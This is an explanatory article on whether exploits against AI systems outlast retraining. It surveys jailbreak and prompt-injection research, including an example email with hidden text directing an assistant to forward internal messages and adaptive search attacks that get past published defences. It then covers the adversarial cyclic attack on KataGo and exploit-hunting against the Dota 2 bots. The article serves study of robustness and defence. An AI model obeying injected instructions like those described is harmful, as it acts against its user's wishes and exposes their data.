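# Do the exploits people find against AI systems survive retraining and scaling?

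## What it means for an exploit to survive

An exploit is a repeatable way of making an AI system fail at something it normally does well. For instance, one arrangement of stones causes Go programs far stronger than any human player to lose large groups they could have saved. Researchers have found exploits against image classifiers, game-playing programs, chatbots, and AI agents that read email or write code for their users. Developers respond by retraining the system on its failures, building a larger one, or adding safeguards, which are protections against misuse inside the model or around it. Because developers can change software after releasing it, a known weakness need not be permanent, but how much this helps depends on how often the repairs last.

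Whether an exploit survives retraining depends on whether it counts as the same exploit after rewording. A developer may retrain a model on a thousand recorded attacks, rerun them all and find that none still works. A week later, a stranger may break the same model with a reworded version of one of them. People who cite such results to argue that exploits do or do not last usually mean different things by survival.

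Adversarial training means training a system on attacks against it so that it learns to answer them correctly. For example, a developer might collect conversations that talked a chatbot past its refusals and train the next version to refuse in each. Many such attacks come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public red-teaming contest held by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

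Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as part of a novel. In a prompt injection, an outsider gets the model to act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, a vulnerable assistant forwards the messages.

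Either kind of attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack is reused without change, as when a tester runs last year's list of jailbreaks against this year's model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and keeps reworking the attack to get past it, for example by learning which phrases a filter blocks and rewriting the text until it passes.

### Three levels of survival

"The exploit survived" can mean that the exact exploit still works, meaning that the same input causes the same failure in the new system. It can mean that a variant from the same exploit family works. An exploit family is a group of exploits that rely on the same weakness but differ in detail. Or it can mean only that attackers can still find some exploit, perhaps one that doesn't resemble the old one.

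Even the narrowest of these claims needs a baseline for how often the attacks work when repeated on the original model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks, somewhat more than half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the model they had originally broken. So if half of a set of recorded attacks still succeed after retraining, the retraining may not have made the model any more resistant to them.

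The successful attacks in the same contest included a family of 63 nearly identical texts, all of which presented the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who taught a model to ignore one of these texts would quite possibly have left the other 62 working.

Defences commonly stop most of the exact exploits they are tested against without stopping the families those exploits belong to. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. One was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, while a search program that proposed attacks, scored them and revised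 the best ones succeeded 96% of the time. Against two other defences, which relied on wording the model's instructions more carefully, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. For those two, the team saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it.

These were mostly research defences, and the attackers had ample computing power. But the gap also appears on current commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Static attempts to disguise a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive ones that revised themselves over many rounds. Anthropic also published results for prompt injection in coding tasks. An automated attacker that Gray Swan had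 trained on earlier Claude models succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A new version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic regards the second test as far more permissive than real conditions because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios it faced in the test, but the earlier version had also done this.

Testing can confirm the broadest claim, that some exploit remains to be found, by finding one, but it can never refute it. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to prove a defence broken. Developers seem to accept this in practice. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on computer-use tasks, with the model reasoning at length before acting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario, and the company responded by planning stronger attacks.

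The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and also cited OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because a perfect score covers only the attacks that were tried. For the next version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, Anthropic took attacks that had worked in testing against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them on newer models. None succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards. This is good evidence that the new system resists those old attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would resist new attacks designed for it.

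### Who finds an exploit and who can use it

People find some exploits by thinking up attacks and trying them. In the Gray Swan contest, four of the five clusters of near-identical attacks each came from a single contestant.

A search program finds other exploits first, and people learn them afterwards. In the Go attack, researchers trained a program to beat a leading Go program, and human players then studied the attacking program's games and learned to win the same way.

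Other exploits need a program from start to finish. Pixel changes too slight for anyone to see can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, and nobody could work out those changes by hand. Some attacks on language models come close to this. One well-known method tunes a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 500 rounds, with 512 queries in each, or about 256,000 in all. A person can paste the string into a chat window but can hardly repair it once it stops working.

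When the question is durability, an exploit that a program finds and a person can learn should count with the human ones, because leaving it out would make systems look sturdier against people than they are. The search only has to be done once. After that, people can learn the exploit without access to the model's inner workings and alter it when a copy fails. With language models, human and machine discovery are also hard to separate. The search programs that Nasr and colleagues used often produced ordinary English, such as an invented company policy that made a harmful step look like a precondition of the user's own task, and anyone who reads one of these can write another.

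### Measures of durability

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets (forbidden requests or test scenarios) on which at least one attempt succeeds. These rates can differ widely. In computer-use tests of Fable 5.1, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so 2 of the 14 scenarios (14%) had a successful attack. On Opus 5, extra detectors for injected text cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

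The rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies selected for scoring only translated the request back into English.

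Whether an exploit survives also depends on exactly what is under attack. Anthropic's own system card for Opus 5, from July 2026, put the coding attacker's success rate at 0.56% of attempts, compared with the later figure of 2.68%. One difference is that the later figure includes requests that a filter passed to an older, weaker model, as happens in the real product.

A success rate doesn't measure the work needed to find an attack. One attack may take an expert weeks to find and then work nine times in ten, while another may take an afternoon and work one time in ten. The number of hours an expert needs to get a first success reflects this work better and is the natural measure for exploits that people find by hand, although it varies with the expert.

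For exploits that a program finds, the comparable measure is the attacker's computing as a share of the defender's. FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, reported that its Go attacker used less than 14% of the computing used to train its opponent, and won 97% of games against a superhuman version of it. A share well below 100% means that attack takes much less computing than defence. If the share rises with each repair, the repairs are making the system harder to attack, even if each one eventually fails.

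Some researchers think a defence should be judged without regard to the resources needed to break it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample resources, arguing that a defence is not secure in the way cryptography is if a day's work on a cluster of rented processors can break it. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a defence is sound, but it is less useful for deciding whether a repair was worth making, because it doesn't distinguish a defence that falls in a minute from one that falls in a month. FAR.AI set a more forgiving standard and would call robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remained.

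### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Cost matters most where an attacker can simply try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an exploit has a p = 1% chance of working on each attempt, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets through at least once 63% of the time. If retraining cuts p to 0.1%, the chance of getting through at least once in a hundred attempts falls to about 10%, but a thousand attempts bring it back to 63%.

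| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. If the defence improves tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which may seriously hinder someone typing by hand but barely slow down someone using a script. With prompt injection, an attacker can even make the attempts all at once by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes.

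Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without using a jailbreak. When they made each request once, the stricter judge counted none of the answers as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, it counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent. Real attacks violate these assumptions in both directions.

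The average success rate per attempt can overstate how many targets repeated attempts will break, partly because targets differ in difficulty. Suppose half the scenarios in a set fall with probability 2% per attempt and the other half never fall. The average is 1%, but after a hundred attempts the attacker has broken about 43% of the set, rather than the 63% expected if all scenarios were equally difficult, and can never pass 50%. Published results show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With equal difficulty and independent attempts, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Claude Fable 5 gave way in 2.5% of attempts on computer-use tasks, which over 200 independent attempts should have broken practically all 14 scenarios, but the attacker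 broke only six.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data from 159 jailbreak requests to confirm that the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially for each single request, as the formula requires. Averaged over requests, it shrinks much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests still failing by 10^b. They proved that this happens when the set contains enough requests with a tiny p, and that the density of requests with p near zero determines b. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the slower curve, because every request eventually got through and there were no highly resistant requests to slow the average decline.

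Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. An adaptive attacker's fortieth attempt draws on the previous thirty-nine, so p rises over time. In the Gray Swan contest, successes against several models began rising much faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. For two models, this change coincided with the discovery of a template that others could reuse. A formula fitted to the early attempts would have badly underestimated the number of later successes.

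Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection limits how much an attacker can gain by retrying. If every failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker with p = 1% has about a 50% chance of succeeding before being banned, even with unlimited attempts. Cutting p to 0.1% reduces that chance to 9%, and the attacker can't make up the difference by trying more times. This works only where someone is monitoring and a ban is hard to evade, so it doesn't work for open-weight models running on the attacker's own machine.

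The formula also gives an upper limit on p when every attempt fails. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, commented on a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts all failed. If the attempts were independent draws from one fixed stock of attacks, we could be 95% confident that p is below about 0.05%. Willison still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The limit would not apply to that person's attacks, because they would come from a different stock.

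## The cyclic attack on Go programs and three attempts to remove it

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found ways to beat the Go program KataGo, including after its developers repaired it, and have published their win rates and how much computing they used. Go should favour the defender, because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and every game has a clear winner. Partly for these reasons, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which tests three defences against a known attack. The defences stopped the original attack almost completely, but new versions of it beat all three.

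### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

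KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu first published in 2019. For any position, the two main outputs of its neural network are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses these to search a tree of possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. The number of positions it examines is called its number of visits, and more visits make it play better. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits to outplay the best humans.

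The network learns by self-play, in which KataGo plays games against itself and uses the tree search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the process repeats.

Self-play can correct a flaw only if the flaw comes up in the games, where one copy of the program can exploit it to beat the other. If neither copy ever steers the game into a certain kind of position, the network gets almost no practice at judging such positions.

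### How the attack works

To look for such positions, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Their program started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

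The attacking program first exploited KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. Repeating the training against the repaired program produced the cyclic attack.

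In a cyclic attack, the attacker first places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a closed ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside, often slowly and between moves in other parts of the board. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could save it, most simply by capturing the weak group in the middle, but plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring, when the game is already lost.

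The attacker's 97% win rate was against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Tseng and colleagues later revised the estimate of the computing used to train the attacker from about 14% of KataGo's to 10%.

The attacking program is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's collection of *Human games*. A program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would have beaten a novice easily, so these losses are good evidence that it was exploiting a specific flaw. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker used KataGo's network to predict Wang's moves, but the team doubts that a better model of his play would have let it win.

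Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the program's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server, and lost the other on points despite capturing the ring. Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it nine stones, which amounts to nine free moves at the start. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

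The attack also works on other Go programs, where a person used it more successfully than the attacking program did. Without further training, the program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still predicted the replies KataGo would make. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their program found it.

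### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. As players online found other cyclic positions, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Nearly all training remained ordinary self-play, which preserved KataGo's general strength.

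This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training against the repaired networks. Afterward it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues next attacked a network from December 2023, which had received a year of the new training. After another round of training, their attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attacker's games to the training as well, and the same attacker won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits against the network of May 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.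 Training this attacker, including its earlier stages, took 9% as much computing as training the KataGo network.

In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues give a more striking result, in which further training raised the old attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92% with 8% of the computing used for the defence. They don't say how many visits KataGo had in those games, so the figures of 75% and 56% are a better guide to how it would do with many visits.

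The researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, expecting to take one back. But taking it back would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids to prevent endless loops. The attacker has arranged the board so that the gift rescues a group that should have been dead. In one game annotated on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo made this mistake twice, first at the top of the board and then on the left, and lost the game because of the second.

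The gift attack took 6% as much computing to train as the network it targeted. It won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, but its success fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. After the developers added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the flaw probably existed before anyone tried to fix the weakness to the cyclic attack.

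### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had been adding positions as people found them. For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues automated this process by training KataGo against the original attacker until its results stopped improving, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. They repeated this for nine rounds. They also made the training much more intensive, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker.

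The final network, v9, was still far stronger than any human. It was slightly weaker at ordinary Go than the KataGo network it started from, which won 66% of their games at equal search. With at least 16 visits, v9 could usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the defended networks rarely won every game against attackers that played very poor Go.

The team then trained the latest attacker again, this time against v9. The attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training used 26% as much computing as v9's total, which includes the computing used to train all the earlier attackers v9 had practised against.

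An outsider wouldn't have those earlier versions to learn from, so the researchers also took the early attacker that had not yet learned about rings and trained it against v9 alone. It still learned a cyclic attack. This attacker gets KataGo to build its ring partly out of bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones that an opponent normally can't separate. Late in the game it threatens to split one. KataGo defends the joint and fills its own last liberty, although it could have captured one of several exposed stones. Trained with less than 5% of the computing used for v9, this attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another new attacker, which starts the game by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

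So v9 did gain protection against attackers who start from scratch, as long as it had time to search. It is hard to say how much, because the attackers' progress was erratic. In rounds five, six and eight, the new attacker did badly against the network it had trained against, which could have looked like success for the defence. But the final attacker beat those networks too, even at high visit counts. The researchers think the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little.

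The rings differed from round to round, mainly in the group at the centre. One attacker used a very large group, while the last used a small diamond of four stones. Human players hardly notice these differences, and anyone who can defend against one of the attacks can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each defence more or less separately. Its two kinds of adversarial training also left some of the same weaknesses. The last attacker won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network.

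### A different architecture

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack all use, or probably use, convolutional networks. In each layer of these networks, a point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points, so information from further away takes many layers to arrive. A ring is a large shape, so this design may have made the programs vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets all parts of the board exchange information within one layer.

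The transformer is estimated to play at about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals (details are on the project's page *Vision transformer*). But the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and 78% at 65,536 visits after further training.

This attacker needed less extra training to beat the transformer, measured in computing, than the transformer's own training had used. The attacker's total computing was more than four times the transformer's, but that ratio overstates how hard the defence was to break, because the total includes all the attacker's earlier training against KataGo and the transformer had only a short training run.

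The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer might do better, but they have evidence that the network's size isn't the main problem. On an 11-by-11 board, where there is much less to process, they built a ring position that Black was winning. With 512 visits of search, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped a single stone, which broke the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was correct because Black was still winning. The transformer had also become more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got stronger in training.

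### Which attacks a person can carry out

Pelrine tried to reproduce four of the new attacks by hand, again after studying the attackers' games and without help during play.

When a person tried the gift attack, it worked only against KataGo playing with a single visit, which is practically no search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. KataGo's mistake is only a few moves deep, so a little extra search in that part of the board reveals it. The attacker must make the gift attractive enough for KataGo to offer while keeping it from searching the following moves closely. The attacking program can do both at up to about 1,000 visits, but a person apparently can't.

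Cyclic attacks are more forgiving, because KataGo's decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. If the attacker's surrounding groups have plenty of liberties, KataGo has to search further ahead to detect the danger. Even so, the attack the researchers first developed against the December 2023 network was hard to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win one game at 512 visits, and in that game he hid the final threat in a move valuable for another reason.

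The larger ring was much easier, and Pelrine used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. The paper reports no attempt by a person against v9.

These are single wins by one expert who had helped develop the attacks, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary player would succeed. But they show that a person could still use the exploit after a year of adversarial training. The training had made the exploit harder to use until the next attacking program found a simpler version that a person could learn.

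### Why the weakness outlasts the training

Wu offered an explanation in comments on a 2023 forum post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is in danger, a network has to count its liberties. A convolutional network could do this by passing partial counts from stone to stone, with each stone adding any liberties of its own. That works when the group has branches but no loops. In a ring, the counts can circle back, so that the network counts the same liberties two or three times and mistakes a doomed group for a safe one.

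A method that handled rings correctly would be harder to learn, would use more of the network's capacity, and would rarely make a difference. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. Wu was a little over 70% confident that this explanation, which combines network design and scarce data, was broadly right.

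There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgements usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but left the rest of the fight intact. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one layer, and adversarial training had changed the same channels in a similar way.

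The transformer experiment is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutional networks. The scarcity of rings in self-play is therefore the more likely cause, since the transformer also learned from self-play.

Developers can't easily fix the scarcity by supplying the missing examples, because ring fights come in an enormous number of kinds, as Wu has since pointed out. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Each group involved can have a different number of liberties, and there can be a ring within the ring. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play covers them well, and what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings. An attacker needs only one kind that the network still gets wrong and has little reason to look for others after finding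 it, so a single attacker's games show the developers only a small part of what they need to fix.

KataGo's developers successfully repaired another weakness. Early versions of the program badly misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening sequence, until the developers added positions from it to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions, and it had the same weakness, which lost it a game against the professional Ryan Li. Adding positions to the training was also the method used for rings, but a known opening sequence gives developers far fewer positions to cover.

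Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one alternative.

### What the repairs achieved

The table shows the strongest cyclic attack on each network in the two studies, with KataGo playing at 4,096 visits. A GPU-day is one day of computation on a single V100, a processor used to train neural networks. The last column compares the attacker's entire training, including stages inherited from earlier attackers, with the entire training of the network it attacked.

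| Network attacked | Attacker's wins | New training for this attack (GPU-days) | Attacker's total computing as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023, 5 months of ring training | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023, 1 year | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years | 75% | 293 | 9% |
| v9, after nine rounds | 59% | 1,005 | 26% |

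The compute needed to develop an attack on KataGo's official networks did not rise with each repair. The attack on the May 2024 network took the least compute and did better than the two before it. Some of this may be luck. Tseng and colleagues think the previous attacker learned slowly because of how they scheduled its training and because it had settled on a ring that was hard to improve. The attackers also built on one another, so an outsider starting from nothing would need more than 293 GPU-days. But these figures give no reason to think that another year of the same training would have removed the vulnerability.

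The nine-round defence did better by this measure: the attacker's share was 26%. Extra search also protects the repaired networks more than the original. The first attacker still won 72% of games against the original network at ten million visits, whereas the best attack on a repaired KataGo won 56% at 65,536. Wang and colleagues likewise found that retraining their attacker took more computing per point of win rate than the original attack.

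The defenders succeeded most clearly against fixed attacks. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to beat attackers it had already met took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Developers can therefore defend against a known attack with relatively little compute. But to learn of an attack, they must either find it themselves, using as much compute as an attacker would, or wait until somebody uses it against them, which in Go means losing a few games.

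Tseng and colleagues suggest that because these repairs took little compute, training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. They would try to generate attacks with less compute or get the network to learn more from each one. Their results suggest that the second would matter more. KataGo had already trained on many variants of the cyclic attack, and v9 on nine successive attackers, without learning the general rule that a human player picks up from a short explanation. None of the defended programs met even the weakest standard the researchers had set, that a program shouldn't lose games an ordinary human player could have saved by taking over for a few moves.

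### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favor. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. Cheon (2026) reported in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo that that win made Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

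The conditions favoured Shin. His two-stone handicap was worth roughly 17 points at the start, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin apparently won without the cyclic attack. Shin planned to avoid fights and protect the initial lead, and chose the Flying Dagger in the second game to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, describes the deciding game, which Shin won by 11.5 points, as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle. A cyclic attack needs a long fight around a surrounded group, and none of these reports mentions such a fight.

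The match is therefore weak evidence of whether the exploit still works, but it gives some idea of how powerful the exploit was. The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means, while Pelrine, an amateur, had used the exploit to beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start. The comparison is rough because the two programs were years apart and ran under different conditions.

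KataGo also gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports stronger play at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The earlier transformer experiment gives some reason to doubt that the new design removes the ring weakness by itself. But that transformer had never trained on hand-made ring positions, whereas the new networks have if they learned from KataGo's usual training games.

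*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, a Go network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers to handle patterns that stretch across the board, including rings. Tseng and colleagues cite a test in which this kind of hybrid resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2026 networks against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues also did not attack the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because they would have had to adapt their software first.

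## Games where people found the weakness, and training against varied opponents

Tseng and colleagues suggested training Go programs against a varied population of opponents. DeepMind had already tried this by 2019 with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI trained its programs for the video game Dota 2 mostly by self-play, then let the public try to find their weaknesses. In both games people looked for weaknesses by playing, whereas Pelrine had learned the cyclic attack from another program.

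### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building called the Ancient in each other's base. Each player controls a powerful character called a hero. Weaker computer-controlled units called creeps march toward the enemy base along three lanes, past defensive towers. In a one-on-one game, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

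OpenAI unveiled a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned the game from scratch by self-play. The first version, from March 2017, beat other bots but got confused against people, so OpenAI began to randomise the units' health, speed and starting level during training. OpenAI (2018) reports that one tester later beat the bot consistently but started to lose once the company increased the randomisation. The change made self-play produce a wider range of situations and didn't target any particular strategy.

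The next repair was narrower. In the week of the debut, the professional Pajkatt won one of three games by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early, then baiting the bot into a fight and healing. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had trained with a few dozen approved sets of items and had never faced an opponent who bought the wand early. OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the approved sets. Over the next four days, the newest versions of the bot won all 18 of their games against the professionals Arteezy, SumaiL and Dendi. OpenAI doesn't mention that any of them tried the early wand, and the bot had improved in other ways too, so these wins are only indirect evidence that the repair worked.

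OpenAI then set up the bot at a public event, where visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to win by any means. They found three kinds of exploit:

- Some players lured creeps away as soon as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Others bought two items that made their hero much faster than the bot's, got an early kill and used the lead to get a second.
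- Several very strong players killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five damage spells in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

OpenAI wrote that it could fix these weaknesses much as it had fixed the one involving the early wand, but it didn't report doing so or retesting the program. The company was already working on the full game, which it expected to require a program that could handle situations that hadn't come up in its training.

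### OpenAI Five in public

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. After it lost to professionals in 2018, OpenAI said the program needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last hand-written rules. The version that beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019 was trained with eight times as much computation as the version that lost.

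Days later, OpenAI opened Five to the public, partly to find out how exploitable it was. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that Five won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for Five. People would probably have lost most of these anyway, but they won 1.0% of the games played to the end, compared with 0.6% of all games.

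One team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all Five's losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins were a streak and that the team used the same strategy throughout. Its players avoided team fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes. They killed Five's creeps outside their own base, which kept in force a rule that makes its buildings harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. Once they had exposed Five's Ancient, Five was slow to defend it.

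A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so this strategy probably beat Five most of the time when that team used it. Five's 99.4% win rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a team that knew the strategy. But the strategy required five coordinated players. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that nobody had found the easy exploits typical of hand-programmed bots. The players who beat Five were on average highly ranked, and the first win came only after 459 games.

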